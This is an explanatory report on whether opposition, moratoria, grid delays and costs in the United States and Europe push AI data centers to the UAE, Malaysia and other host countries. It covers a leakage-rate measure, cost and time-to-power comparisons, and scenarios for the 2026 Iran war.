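# Relocating AI data centers to the Gulf, Malaysia and other host countries

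## What does it mean for AI computing to relocate?

AI computing relocates when a company builds a data center in one country that it would otherwise have built in another. Companies trying to build in the United States and Europe now face local opposition, slow permits and a shortage of grid power, while the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and other countries offer land, electricity, capital and quick approval. Some opponents of data centers want to protect a landscape or household power bills, so they succeed when a project leaves the area, wherever it goes. Others want to reduce or delay AI computing worldwide, and moving a project abroad may do very little to achieve that.

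### What an AI data center is

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses chips specialised for AI, with the power and cooling to run them. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia or chips that large technology companies design for themselves, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI, a research group whose estimates are the source of most public figures on AI data centers, counts several buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or operator and are close together, within 10 km as a rule of thumb.

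The size of a data center is usually measured by its IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50%. The 96 sites that Epoch AI follows have 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of total capacity, compared with a peak demand of about 11 GW for New York City. Their average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity. The largest, Amazon's campus for the AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW. Four of the five largest are in the United States, and the other, with 473 MW, is in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. The record size for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

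Power is an imperfect measure of computing capacity because chips differ in how much work they do per watt. Analysts therefore also express capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. This changes the ranking, with Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, first at 1.11 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW and New Carlisle third at 818,000. Colossus 2 has about one and a half times as much computing capacity per megawatt as New Carlisle, so comparing gigawatts lost in one country with gigawatts gained in another could be off by a similar factor.

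Companies publish only part of this. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its staff find sites through news reports and satellite images, study permits and company disclosures, and then use models to estimate power, computing and cost.

The five largest hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centers worldwide), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of the most advanced models rent the chips they use to train and run them from hyperscalers and other cloud companies. Epoch AI also finds that a lot of the world's AI computing does not go to the top developers.

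Epoch AI warns that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because so much AI computing is rented. A developer in San Francisco can train a model on chips in Malaysia and move only data. Relocation therefore means a change in where the chips run, while who owns them and whose models they run can stay the same.

### Why some computing can go almost anywhere

AI companies use their chips mainly for training, which is making a model, and inference, which is running the finished model to answer users or do tasks. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, so they need to be close together or have very fast links. They exchange far less data with the outside world. The developer sends in the training data and, weeks or months later, takes out the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. No user is waiting for a reply, so the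 site can be wherever there is power. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes training runs as "far less location-dependent" than inference.

Inference benefits from being near users when someone is waiting for the answer. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a round trip to a data center 10,000 km away takes at least a tenth of a second. That delay is a nuisance in a voice conversation but hardly matters for a software agent that works for an hour before it reports. According to Brookings, being near users also lowers bandwidth costs. Still, much AI work can be done far from users. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that many AI workloads can shift across time or location in response to electricity prices.

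How much AI computing can relocate depends partly on the balance between training and inference, which nobody outside the companies knows well. Brookings summarizes the disagreement. The International Energy Agency says AI's energy use has already "shifted decisively from training to inference", while the consultancy McKinsey projected that inference would not overtake training until 2027. A 2025 report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute found the trend unclear, since higher demand may lead developers to train still larger models. A shift towards inference would tie somewhat more computing to the places where users live, but less than inference's share of computing suggests, because so much inference now consists of long tasks.

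Laws also restrict where AI computing can move, even when a move is technically possible. Some countries require certain data to stay within their borders, and the most capable chips need a US export licence for many destinations.

### Where AI computing stands today

The United States had around 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025 and the European Union had less than 5%, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle alone. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no large publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation.

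The often-repeated three-quarters figure rests on incomplete data. Epoch AI calculated it in May 2025, along with 15% for China, from a list of known computing clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which introduced the list, drew on 500 systems. The list covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and some companies and sectors reported more fully than others. Epoch AI has since retired the list but maintains that the overall distribution was broadly representative. The figure for China is the least certain. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch's data, treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because coverage was limited and the country's computing infrastructure was opaque.

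Epoch's newer method tracks chips instead of buildings. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that mounts finished silicon for use, so customs records show much about where they go next. Using these records and an allowance for chips that China makes itself, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share of new computing was higher in the first half of 2026, at 78%, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share is about 18% by number of chips but about 10% by computing power, because Chinese buyers rely more on weaker chips.

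Two quite different methods give nearly the same American share, which is good reason to trust it. However, customs data can miss smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Its median estimate for all smuggling into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chips that a dealer declares for one country and ships on to another can be counted under the wrong country, and Malaysia is one of the host countries (countries where a foreign company's data center stands) that matter most here.

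Counts of data centers and lists of giant AI sites are poor substitutes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but most of them have little to do with AI. Lists of giant AI sites leave out too much. The 60 or so largest sites running or under construction in July 2026 made up about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing, according to Liang (2026) in the trade paper DIGITIMES.

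A country's share of the world's AI computing capacity can change quickly. Stanford HAI estimates that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, about 70% of the capacity running at the end of any year is less than a year old. National shares could therefore look different by 2028 if new chips go to Abu Dhabi instead of Virginia, even if no existing data center moves.

### Four fates of a blocked project

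If a county refuses a data center's permit, or a state passes a moratorium (a temporary legal ban on new data centers or on permits for them), one of four things can happen to the computing planned for the project.

AI computing may move within a country, leaving the national total unchanged. This is the obvious result of a purely local ban, particularly in the United States, where conditions vary so much from place to place. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that fast American construction happens largely in favourable states like Texas, not in California.

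AI computing may move to a neighboring country with much the same law, rather than as far as the Gulf. Some developers have reportedly turned from Germany to Belgium because of the backlog for connections to the German grid.

The planned computing may arrive late because the developer waits for the permit, the grid connection or the end of a lawsuit, and then builds on the original site. When capacity more than triples each year, a one-year delay greatly reduces the computing available in the world that year, though a count taken five years later will not show the delay.

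The planned computing may also never be built anywhere. This outcome is the hardest to establish, because a company can give up a project while another owner installs the computing elsewhere. Chips are the most expensive part of a data center and typically arrive at the end of construction. When a permit fails early, most of the money is therefore still unspent, and the chips can go to another buyer, perhaps in another country. If chips are scarce, some buyer is probably waiting. Establishing this outcome therefore requires checking whether the world has less computing as a result, beyond tracing what the original developer did next.

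One project can have several of these outcomes at once. A company that planned 1 GW in one place might build half of it there, two years late, and the rest in another state.

### Building abroad that would have happened anyway

A new AI data center in a host country is not by itself a sign of relocation. Brookings notes that overseas AI infrastructure already plays an important part in serving users around the world. A hyperscaler with customers in Southeast Asia or the Gulf would want some inference capacity there even if it faced no local opposition to building in Virginia. Rules that keep data within national borders also lead companies to build locally.

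Money from host governments is a separate motive. Developers of advanced AI need enormous amounts of private capital, and investors in the UAE and Saudi Arabia have used sovereign wealth (state investment funds) to buy stakes in AI infrastructure. A government that wants a domestic AI industry may pay for a campus regardless of how easy it is to get permits in Ohio or Frankfurt. It may also offer cheap energy and permissive siting rules, which would attract some companies even without the funding. Whether and by how much a Gulf site is cheaper or faster is a different question.

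The test in each case is whether the computing would have been built in the host country without the restriction at home. A site's purpose offers some evidence. A modest inference site near a large city probably serves that city. A very large training campus far from most of its owner's customers is more likely to be a relocation, since training doesn't need to be near users, but it may just as well be there because a sovereign fund paid for it.

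### The leakage rate

Climate economists speak of leakage when a limit on emissions in one country causes emissions to rise in another. The same idea applies to computing. The leakage rate, L, is the computing added abroad because of a restriction, as a share of the computing that the restriction prevented at home:

L = (computing added abroad because of the restriction) / (computing prevented at home)

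The net reduction in the world's computing follows from it:

Net reduction = (computing prevented at home) × (1 − L)

At L = 0, global computing falls by the full amount of the domestic cut. At L = 100%, all of the computing cut at home moves abroad, and the global total is unchanged. L could exceed 100% if a company that goes abroad because it can't find a site at home finds it easy to build there and builds more than it first planned.

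In a hypothetical example, a country's restrictions stop projects with 14 GW of IT power. Developers rebuild 4 GW elsewhere in the country, which leaves 10 GW prevented at home. Over the same years, host countries add 8 GW, but they would have added 5 GW anyway, for local users or with their own governments' money. The restrictions therefore account for 3 GW of the increase abroad. L is 3/10, or 30%, and the net cut is 10 × (1 − 0.3) = 7 GW. Mistakenly counting all 8 GW as relocation would put L at 80% and the net cut at 2 GW.

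The answer also depends on the date, so a leakage rate given without one can mislead in either direction. Suppose that 5 GW of the missing computing opens at home after all, three years late. From then on, the restriction prevents only 5 GW at home, the leakage rate L rises to 60%, and the net cut falls to 2 GW, even though nothing more has happened abroad.

No one can simply count either half of the fraction. Even the number of data centers that companies finish is uncertain. In *There’s an awful lot we don’t know about data centers*, Yglesias (2026) could not find the figures to compare construction in 2025 with earlier years. The computing that a restriction prevented is even harder to estimate, since some announced projects would have failed without it for lack of money, power or customers. A rising American share of new computing does not settle the matter either, because the share might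 have risen faster without the restrictions.

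## What is pushing AI data centers out of the United States and Europe?

Few of the pressures on AI data centers in the United States and Europe are bans on building. Most bans are local, so a developer can try another county or state. Electricity shortages affect far more places than bans do, but they usually delay a project rather than ending it. New charges and lost tax breaks raise costs, though usually by little compared with the price of the chips.

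### Public opposition

Most Americans do not want an AI data center near them. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, a September 2026 analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, cites a Gallup poll in which 70% opposed building one in their area. A national survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in June and July 2026 found that local opposition had risen from 49% to 61% in four months. Nearly 70% of Democrats were opposed, along with 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents. Opposition was highest among people under 30, at 70%. The 12-point rise is too large to be chance in a national poll of the usual size, but the difference between the Gallup and Annenberg figures may only reflect wording or timing.

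Both polls asked about the respondent's own area. Someone who objects to a data center nearby may not mind one in another state or in Abu Dhabi, so these figures show little about how many Americans want less AI computing overall. A Bowling Green State University poll from October 2026 comes closer to measuring that: 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centers. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that poll and lists voters' main worries, most of them local: water, electricity demand, land, noise and pressure on nearby grids.

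### Local bans and refusals

Most refusals of data centers come through local governments' control of land use. A council may decline to rezone farmland for industry, or residents may vote to change the town charter. On November 3, 2026, voters favoured limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by the election reference site Ballotpedia. They approved five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria. They also defeated four measures to rezone land in Wilmington, Ohio, and one to allow data centers on a site in Boulder City, Nevada. Nine of the 40 results were advisory, including all seven in Illinois.

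Partial bans can exclude nearly all large AI projects. The Ohio towns of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury voted to ban data centers that use more than 25 MW, Trapnell reports. That limit is about a fortieth of the IT power of Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana.

A company cannot build a large project under such a ban, even if it offers payment or changes the design, but the ban covers only one town. A company that Sunbury turns away can look elsewhere in Ohio, which has more than 200 operating data centers, or in Indiana. It loses some months and the money it spent on the first site. Local bans would have a much larger effect if they spread to most places with both land and spare power.

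### New York's moratorium

A statewide moratorium is harder to avoid. New York introduced the country's first on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. No other state appears to have followed by early December. The order stops the state's Department of Environmental Conservation from deciding on discretionary permits for data centers that can use 50 MW or more. Applications that the department had declared complete before July 14 can proceed. So can facilities mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The order does not affect local permits, and a project that needs no discretionary state permit can go ahead.

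Hochul's press release, in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, describes a pause of up to one year, but the order has no fixed end date. It lasts until the state finishes an environmental impact statement on data centers, according to law firm Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). A delay in that study would therefore extend the moratorium.

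Requests for nearly 12 GW of data center load were waiting for a New York grid connection in May 2026, and more than 8 GW of that had joined the queue in 2025. Not all of this load is computing that the moratorium prevented, because developers often request connections they may never use. Hochul's plans include an insurance pool to protect other customers against such speculative requests. New York has also not been a destination for the largest data centers, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the halted development at $10 billion, which is less than it costs to build a single gigawatt campus and fill it with chips.

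The state legislature wants to go further. A bill it passed on June 4 would define data centers of 20 MW or more as large and set separate electricity and water rates for them. It would also add renewable energy and labour obligations for data centers of 5 MW or more. But unlike the governor's order, it would exempt projects already under construction. The bill had not yet reached Hochul on December 2, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.

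Elsewhere, proposals far outnumber laws. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that fourteen state legislatures had introduced restrictions on new data centers by July 2026. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* counts more than 300 data center bills of all kinds. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium earlier in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town struggling after its mill closed. Most of the restrictions in force come from cities, towns and counties. The total number of these local restrictions is uncertain, but the November ballots alone produced 20 bans and moratoria. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium, but it is not law.

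### What the midterms changed

The November 2026 elections could matter most in states where data centers have been easy to build. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had urged the outgoing governor, Greg Abbott, to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet to pass restrictions. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine, Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, have also called for a pause, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). Democrats took control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity prices, for the first time since 1996.

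None of these calls is policy yet, and the new governors don't take office until January 2027. Hinojosa will have a Democratic majority in the Texas House, but Bonatesta does not list the Texas Senate among the chambers changing hands, so a law would need Republican votes. Hochul's order shows that a governor can sometimes act alone. It is less clear whether a Texas governor could, since state environmental permits may not give the office as much control over a project there. Voters also may not have elected these candidates because of data centers. Ruddock, a critic of the industry, acknowledges that one issue rarely decides a statewide race.

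A pause in Texas would push more data centers abroad than all the town bans combined. While Texas stays open, companies that other states turn away can build there instead of leaving the country. If Texas and Georgia both stopped approving data centers, many more developers would have to choose between waiting and building abroad.

### Waiting for electricity

Blum (2026) considers power the biggest obstacle to getting AI data centers running (*Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*). A developer that wants a few hundred megawatts applies to the local utility, which studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load. If they can't, the developer waits for new equipment, and sometimes for a new power station or transmission line. These can take much longer to build than the data center. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that grid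 constraints could delay about 20% of planned data centers, AGSI reports.

Equipment shortages also delay new data centers. Every large site needs transformers to reduce high-voltage power to a level its buildings can use. Imports met 71% of American demand for large power transformers in 2023, according to a US International Trade Commission assessment that AGSI cites. New White House restrictions on foreign grid components may therefore slow construction in the next few years, even if they eventually encourage American factories to make more of these components.

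Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own electricity on site, known as behind-the-meter power. The first Colossus data center in Memphis ran partly on mobile gas turbines in 2024 while its owner waited for more grid power. On-site gas lets developers pay more to avoid a long delay, but only if they can get turbines. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines, told investors in December 2025 that it had sold nearly all its output through 2028. A gas plant also needs an air permit. In New York, the same department issues air permits and the data center permits that Hochul has paused, so on-site gas is not an easy way around the moratorium.

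Grid queues overstate how much computing is waiting for power. Developers apply to several utilities for one project, and some apply before they have land or a customer. In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator allowed AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, to charge new data centers above 25 MW for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests to AEP Ohio then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Much of that 17 GW was probably for projects that would never have been built, so counting it as computing lost to restrictions would greatly overstate the effect of those restrictions.

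### New charges and lost tax breaks

Politicians in both parties now want data centers to pay for the power stations and lines they need, so that households don't. New York is considering upfront payments towards the grid and a requirement that data centers fund new clean generation. Hochul also wants to repeal the state's sales tax exemption for very large data centers. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico has called for ending a similar exemption, though the decision belongs to the state legislature. The Texas exemption's projected cost is approaching $3.3 billion, according to the research group Good Jobs First.

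Of these charges, sales tax can cost much more than higher electricity rates, because it applies to the chips. A campus with 1 GW of capacity that draws 700 MW on average uses about 6.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour adds about $61 million to its annual bill. That is a small sum for a site that costs tens of billions of dollars to build and equip. At the Texas state rate of 6.25%, a company that buys $20 billion of chips and servers would owe $1.25 billion in sales tax without the exemption, about as much as the extra cent would cost over 20 years. It would owe tax again when it replaced the chips.

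Even a $1.25 billion charge is more likely to push a company to another American state with an exemption than out of the country. Such charges also make some projects easier to approve because they address the complaint that residents will pay for a technology company's electricity.

### Europe's slower grids and dearer power

Europe has had fewer reported bans on data centers than the United States, but longer waits for grid connections. In June 2025 the energy think tank Ember reported that new data centers in the established hubs of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin waited an average of seven to ten years for a connection, and up to 13 years in the worst cases. For an AI company, a wait that long is close to a refusal, because several generations of chips will become outdated before the site opens. Dublin and Amsterdam have also restricted new data centers directly at times.

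Power costs more in Europe too. The IEA's review of electricity markets in mid-2025 put prices for energy-intensive industry in the EU at about twice the American level. If the gap is five cents per kilowatt-hour, the campus in the calculation above would pay about $300 million more a year than it would in the United States, which is enough to influence the choice of site, particularly for training.

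Permit conditions vary by country. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 required data centers opening from July 2026 to reuse at least 10% of their energy, for example by sending waste heat to nearby homes. Developers can comply, but they need a buyer for the heat, which rules out some remote sites. France has been more welcoming. Its net electricity exports reached a record 89 terawatt-hours in 2024, and in February 2025 its government offered developers 35 sites. A company that gives up on Frankfurt may therefore find power in France, just as some have reportedly turned to Belgium.

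The EU wants more AI computing within its borders. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years. It also announced a Cloud and AI Development Act to ease construction, and €20 billion for up to five very large AI sites, which it calls gigafactories. In December 2025 the Commission proposed faster permits for power grids. Britain, outside the EU, began designating AI Growth Zones in 2025, where projects get help with planning permission and grid connections. New power lines still take years to build once permitted, so these measures will probably do little for a company that wants to switch on its chips in 2027.

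Unlike the United States, the EU has only a small share of the world's AI computing, so it has little to lose to other regions. Its restrictions mostly affect where companies choose to build new data centers, which makes relocation from Europe especially hard to see in the data.

### What keeps projects in the United States

Congress has acted on the shortage of power by passing the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed it on November 19, 2026, and the House followed on December 1 by 249 votes to 176, with 46 Democrats in favour. President Donald Trump signed it on December 3, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

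The act changes how federal agencies approve power stations, transmission lines and pipelines. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study a project's effects before they approve it, which often takes five years or more. The new act tightens the deadlines, excludes projects with limited federal involvement and generally gives opponents 150 days to challenge an approval in court, according to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). It also makes it harder for a presidential administration to withdraw permits and aims to make data centers pay for their own power. Many environmental groups opposed it. Representative Jared Huffman, a Democrat, called it the most sweeping rollback of environmental protections in modern history.

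The permitting act's main benefit for AI data centers is a shorter wait for grid power, but this will come slowly because each line and power station still has to be built after approval. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the bill's negotiators, wants it to produce more renewable energy, which Trump has not been keen to support (Portuondo, 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*). If the administration favours gas, new plants will compete for the same scarce turbines. The act offers local governments technical advice on data centers, but its main provisions concern federal approvals, while Sunbury's ban and New York's moratorium rest on local and state law.

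Technology companies are trying to win over communities by promising to take fewer subsidies, keep fewer secrets and pay more to places that accept their data centers, according to Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. These promises may help where a council is still negotiating, but they will help less in towns that have already written a ban into their charters, because residents would have to vote again to lift it.

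On November 20, Trump also threatened US companies with "a tremendous tax" if they built data centers in other countries. He gave no details of how it would work and said he had not yet told his own officials about the plan. Such a tax would not shorten the wait for power connections in the United States. Developers who could neither get a connection there nor afford the tax would have to delay their projects instead of moving them abroad.

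## Is it cheaper or faster to build in the Gulf?

An AI data center in the Gulf probably costs about as much as one in the United States. It may open slightly sooner, by two months on the best estimate, but the evidence for this is weak. The Gulf has a much clearer advantage over Germany, or over an American project that has already been delayed by a year. The published comparisons all model hypothetical sites, because companies keep most of their actual costs secret.

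### Why location changes little of the cost

Chips account for most of the cost of an AI data center, and their price hardly varies between Abu Dhabi and Texas. Epoch AI estimates that a typical American site with 1 GW of IT power, using servers built around Nvidia's GB200 chips, costs its owner $8.5 billion a year. The figure includes running costs and an annual charge for capital, which spreads the price of the equipment over its useful life and adds the return that investors expect. This charge is 24 cents a year for each dollar spent on servers and networks, and 13 cents for each dollar spent on the building, because the building lasts longer.

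Servers and other computing equipment make up around 70% of the cost of building and equipping a data center, according to the breakdown Phillips-Robins and colleagues use, or around 80% according to Bank of America. At 70%, they account for about 81% of the annual capital charge, so putting up the building for a fifth less would reduce that charge by less than 4%.

Electricity is also a small part of the total annual cost. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, average use of 71% of capacity, and 14% extra for cooling and other overhead. That comes to about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total, so power at half the American price would save the owner 3.5%. The lifespan of the computing equipment makes a much bigger difference. The site would cost about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasted three years, and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

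Location looks far more important in studies that leave out the chips. McKinsey's *Colocation data centers* compares 100 MW sites whose tenants bring their own servers. Over its lifetime, a site in one of China's big cities costs about $200 per megawatt-hour it uses, while one in London costs nearly $380, mostly because electricity there costs 1.9 times as much. Epoch AI's American site, with its chips, costs about $1,200 per megawatt-hour. The $180 gap between London and China is about 90% of the cost of the Chinese site without chips, but only about 15% of the cost of Epoch AI's site.

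The same correction applies to the most striking estimate in favour of moving. In *Moving bits instead of watts*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026) estimated construction costs in more than 4,000 regions and modelled placing new data centers where power, water, fibre links and land were favourable. Construction costs in the model were 44 to 47% lower than if energy supplies were expanded for the existing hubs. The Arabian Peninsula was among the preferred locations, along with Canada and the Nordic countries. These costs include buildings, cooling, electrical systems and on-site power, but not chips. If the included items make up 20 to 30% of what a company spends, the saving is about 9 to 14% of the total. A company choosing between Texas and Abu Dhabi should expect to save less, because the model compares the best sites in the world with some of the most congested.

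The cost of building a data center varies less between countries than wages and land prices would suggest. In KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026), construction costs 26% more in Britain than in Spain, but the price of the mechanical and electrical equipment that owners buy differs by only 8% across Europe. Staffing a 30 MW site costs about $2.5 million a year in the UAE, compared with $4 million in the United States. That saves $50,000 per megawatt, or about 0.6% of the $8.5 million a year that Epoch AI estimates a megawatt costs in total. KPMG's figures are for ordinary cloud data centers, and AI sites may need more specialists, but even a much larger wage gap would have little effect on the total cost.

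### What a delay costs

A data center earns nothing until its chips are running, so a site that is slow to build can be worth less than an expensive one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to compare the effects of delays and higher costs. It covers a 100 MW site, paid for from a hyperscaler's own profits, in each of ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States.

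The site has GB200 chips, which the owner replaces every four years, and it reaches full capacity a year after opening. The chips are busy 70% of the time and initially earn $10 an hour, but the price falls as better chips come out. The researchers subtract the costs of construction, equipment, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes from twelve years of this revenue. They add the site's possible value at the end, which they set at eight times its average annual earnings. They discount future sums by about 6% a year, after inflation, because money is worth less the later it arrives. The result is the site's life-cycle value, which is roughly $10 billion in the United States.

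They then changed one condition at a time to see how much value the American site would lose:

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
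| Extra cooling in a hot climate, compared with Finland | $60 million |

By these figures, a company should be willing to pay double for electricity if that lets it open a year earlier. Losing state tax incentives, which several American politicians now want to end, costs about as much as a six-month delay.

The loss from a delay follows almost directly from the discount rate. Opening a year late postpones both the revenue and the purchase of the chips, and at a 6% rate, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth about $570 million less today. The owner does not lose a whole year's revenue, which would be more than $2 billion. It could lose much more than $550 million, though, if it had already paid for chips that sat unused, or if a competitor used the year to train a better model and take the owner's customers.

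The estimates for particular months are rough because the model discounts by whole years. One extra month can push the chip purchase into the next year and make a later opening look better than an earlier one. That is why the first six months of delay cost $353 million and the next six only $190 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the overall trends more reliable than any single figure.

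### Which country is fastest

Time to power is the time from a project's approval until its first chips are running. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate it at about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Each figure is the average of a case where the site waits for the grid and a case where it starts on its own gas turbines. Including the gas-turbine case helps explain why the German figure is much shorter than the seven to ten years Ember reported for grid connections in hubs such as Frankfurt.

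The UAE's two-month lead over the United States is too small to rely on. The researchers based the American estimate on Epoch AI's records of 20 large projects, some still under construction, which averaged 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because connection queues had lengthened and the records might over-represent unusually fast projects. Without that adjustment, the American average would be 19 months, three months faster than the UAE's.

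The estimate for the UAE depends largely on a single project, Stargate UAE, which was still under construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate to high confidence in their American timeline and moderate to low confidence in the others. The UAE can probably build quickly because its officials can direct state-owned utilities to prioritize AI data centers. American developers can also be very fast. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had its first 147 MW running in thirteen months.

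These timelines also exclude most of the delay that local opposition causes, because they start only after a developer has chosen a site and obtained its main permits. The American figure assumes a welcoming state such as Texas, so a refused rezoning in Ohio or New York's moratorium would not lengthen it. An industry operator told the researchers that developers usually seek permits for several sites at once, or buy sites that other firms have prepared. So one refusal may not delay a company much. But if approved sites became scarce nationwide, companies would face a delay that the 24 months do not include.

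Moving can help more when the alternative is a long wait for a grid connection. Qu and colleagues project that 10 to 15% of the world's data centers will still be waiting for one in 2030 if countries keep expanding their own grids to serve them. Putting new sites where power is available could bring more than 95% of this delayed capacity online. Their model covers power, water, fibre, land and financial risk. Companies may also need US export licences.

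### How a year changes the ranking

On these timelines, the UAE ranks first and the United States second. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the UAE's lead at about 3.5% of life-cycle value, or $350 million. At around $60 million a month, the UAE's two-month speed advantage would account for only about a third of that. The rest must come from other differences, perhaps lower company taxes, or from the model's discounting by whole years.

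Small differences in revenue could cancel the UAE's lead. The researchers assume that a chip earns the same everywhere, but calculate that 5% more revenue would raise a site's value by 8.5%. If customers paid about 2% more for computing in the United States, the UAE would lose its advantage. When the researchers checked cloud prices in January 2026, most of the countries in the model were within 10% of one another, a much wider range than 2%.

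A one-year delay in the United States changes the ranking more, moving the country from second to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Only the UAE is in the Gulf, so even a serious slowdown in American construction would not necessarily send AI computing there. Finland and Canada have cheap power and cool climates. India's slow projects offset its low construction costs, but it would rise from fifth to second if it could build a year faster. It could also rank higher than the model shows, because the model leaves out a planned tax holiday for foreign-owned data centers.

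The US would also overtake the UAE and regain first place if American projects became nine months faster, even with no change in the Gulf. The new federal permitting law might help with that, although its effects will be slow.

Projects take longest in Germany, 20 months longer than in the UAE. That difference is worth roughly $900 million at the rates in the table above. But a company leaving Germany would save most of that time by going to Texas instead.

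### Two versions of a war

Phillips-Robins and colleagues assumed peace when they ranked the UAE first. They also worked out two scenarios for the 2026 war with Iran, which had disrupted Emirati ports and could make it harder to recruit engineers. Both scenarios are only illustrative, because good data on the war's effects was scarce in June.

In the short war, construction takes six months longer, everything except the computing equipment costs 10% more, and insurance against war damage costs 0.5% of the total investment each year. The UAE site's value falls to 1.7% below that of the American site. In the prolonged war, the delay is a year, the extra construction cost is 20% and the insurance premium is 1%. The UAE drops to sixth place, 7.8% behind the United States.

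The delay causes about two-thirds of the damage in the short war. In the prolonged war it causes about half, and insurance and higher construction costs cause the rest.

The scenarios may understate the cost of insurance. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold to 5% of the insured value, five times the premium in their prolonged-war scenario. KPMG's European figures suggest that the building and its equipment cost $10 million to $12 million per megawatt, so a 100 MW site, including chips, might cost $3.5 billion to $4 billion. Insuring all of it at 5% would cost $175 million to $200 million a year, and three years of premiums would cost about as much as a one-year delay. Premiums may not stay that high, and an owner might insure only part of the site, but an uninsured owner could lose billions of dollars of chips in one attack.

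### GovAI's comparison

*Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a paper by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, compares only the costs of building and running a 100 MW data center in the UAE and the United States. It found that the total costs were similar. The United States had cheaper energy, a more suitable natural environment and an established data center industry. Its main disadvantages were more expensive construction and permitting delays. GovAI considered its estimates provisional because the UAE had no completed data center above 100 MW and published few costs.

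Energy for a data center can be cheaper in the United States than in the Gulf, despite the Gulf's oil and gas, because the cost depends on the utility's price and how much electricity is used for cooling. The United States also has abundant gas, and many of its data centers are in cooler places than Abu Dhabi.

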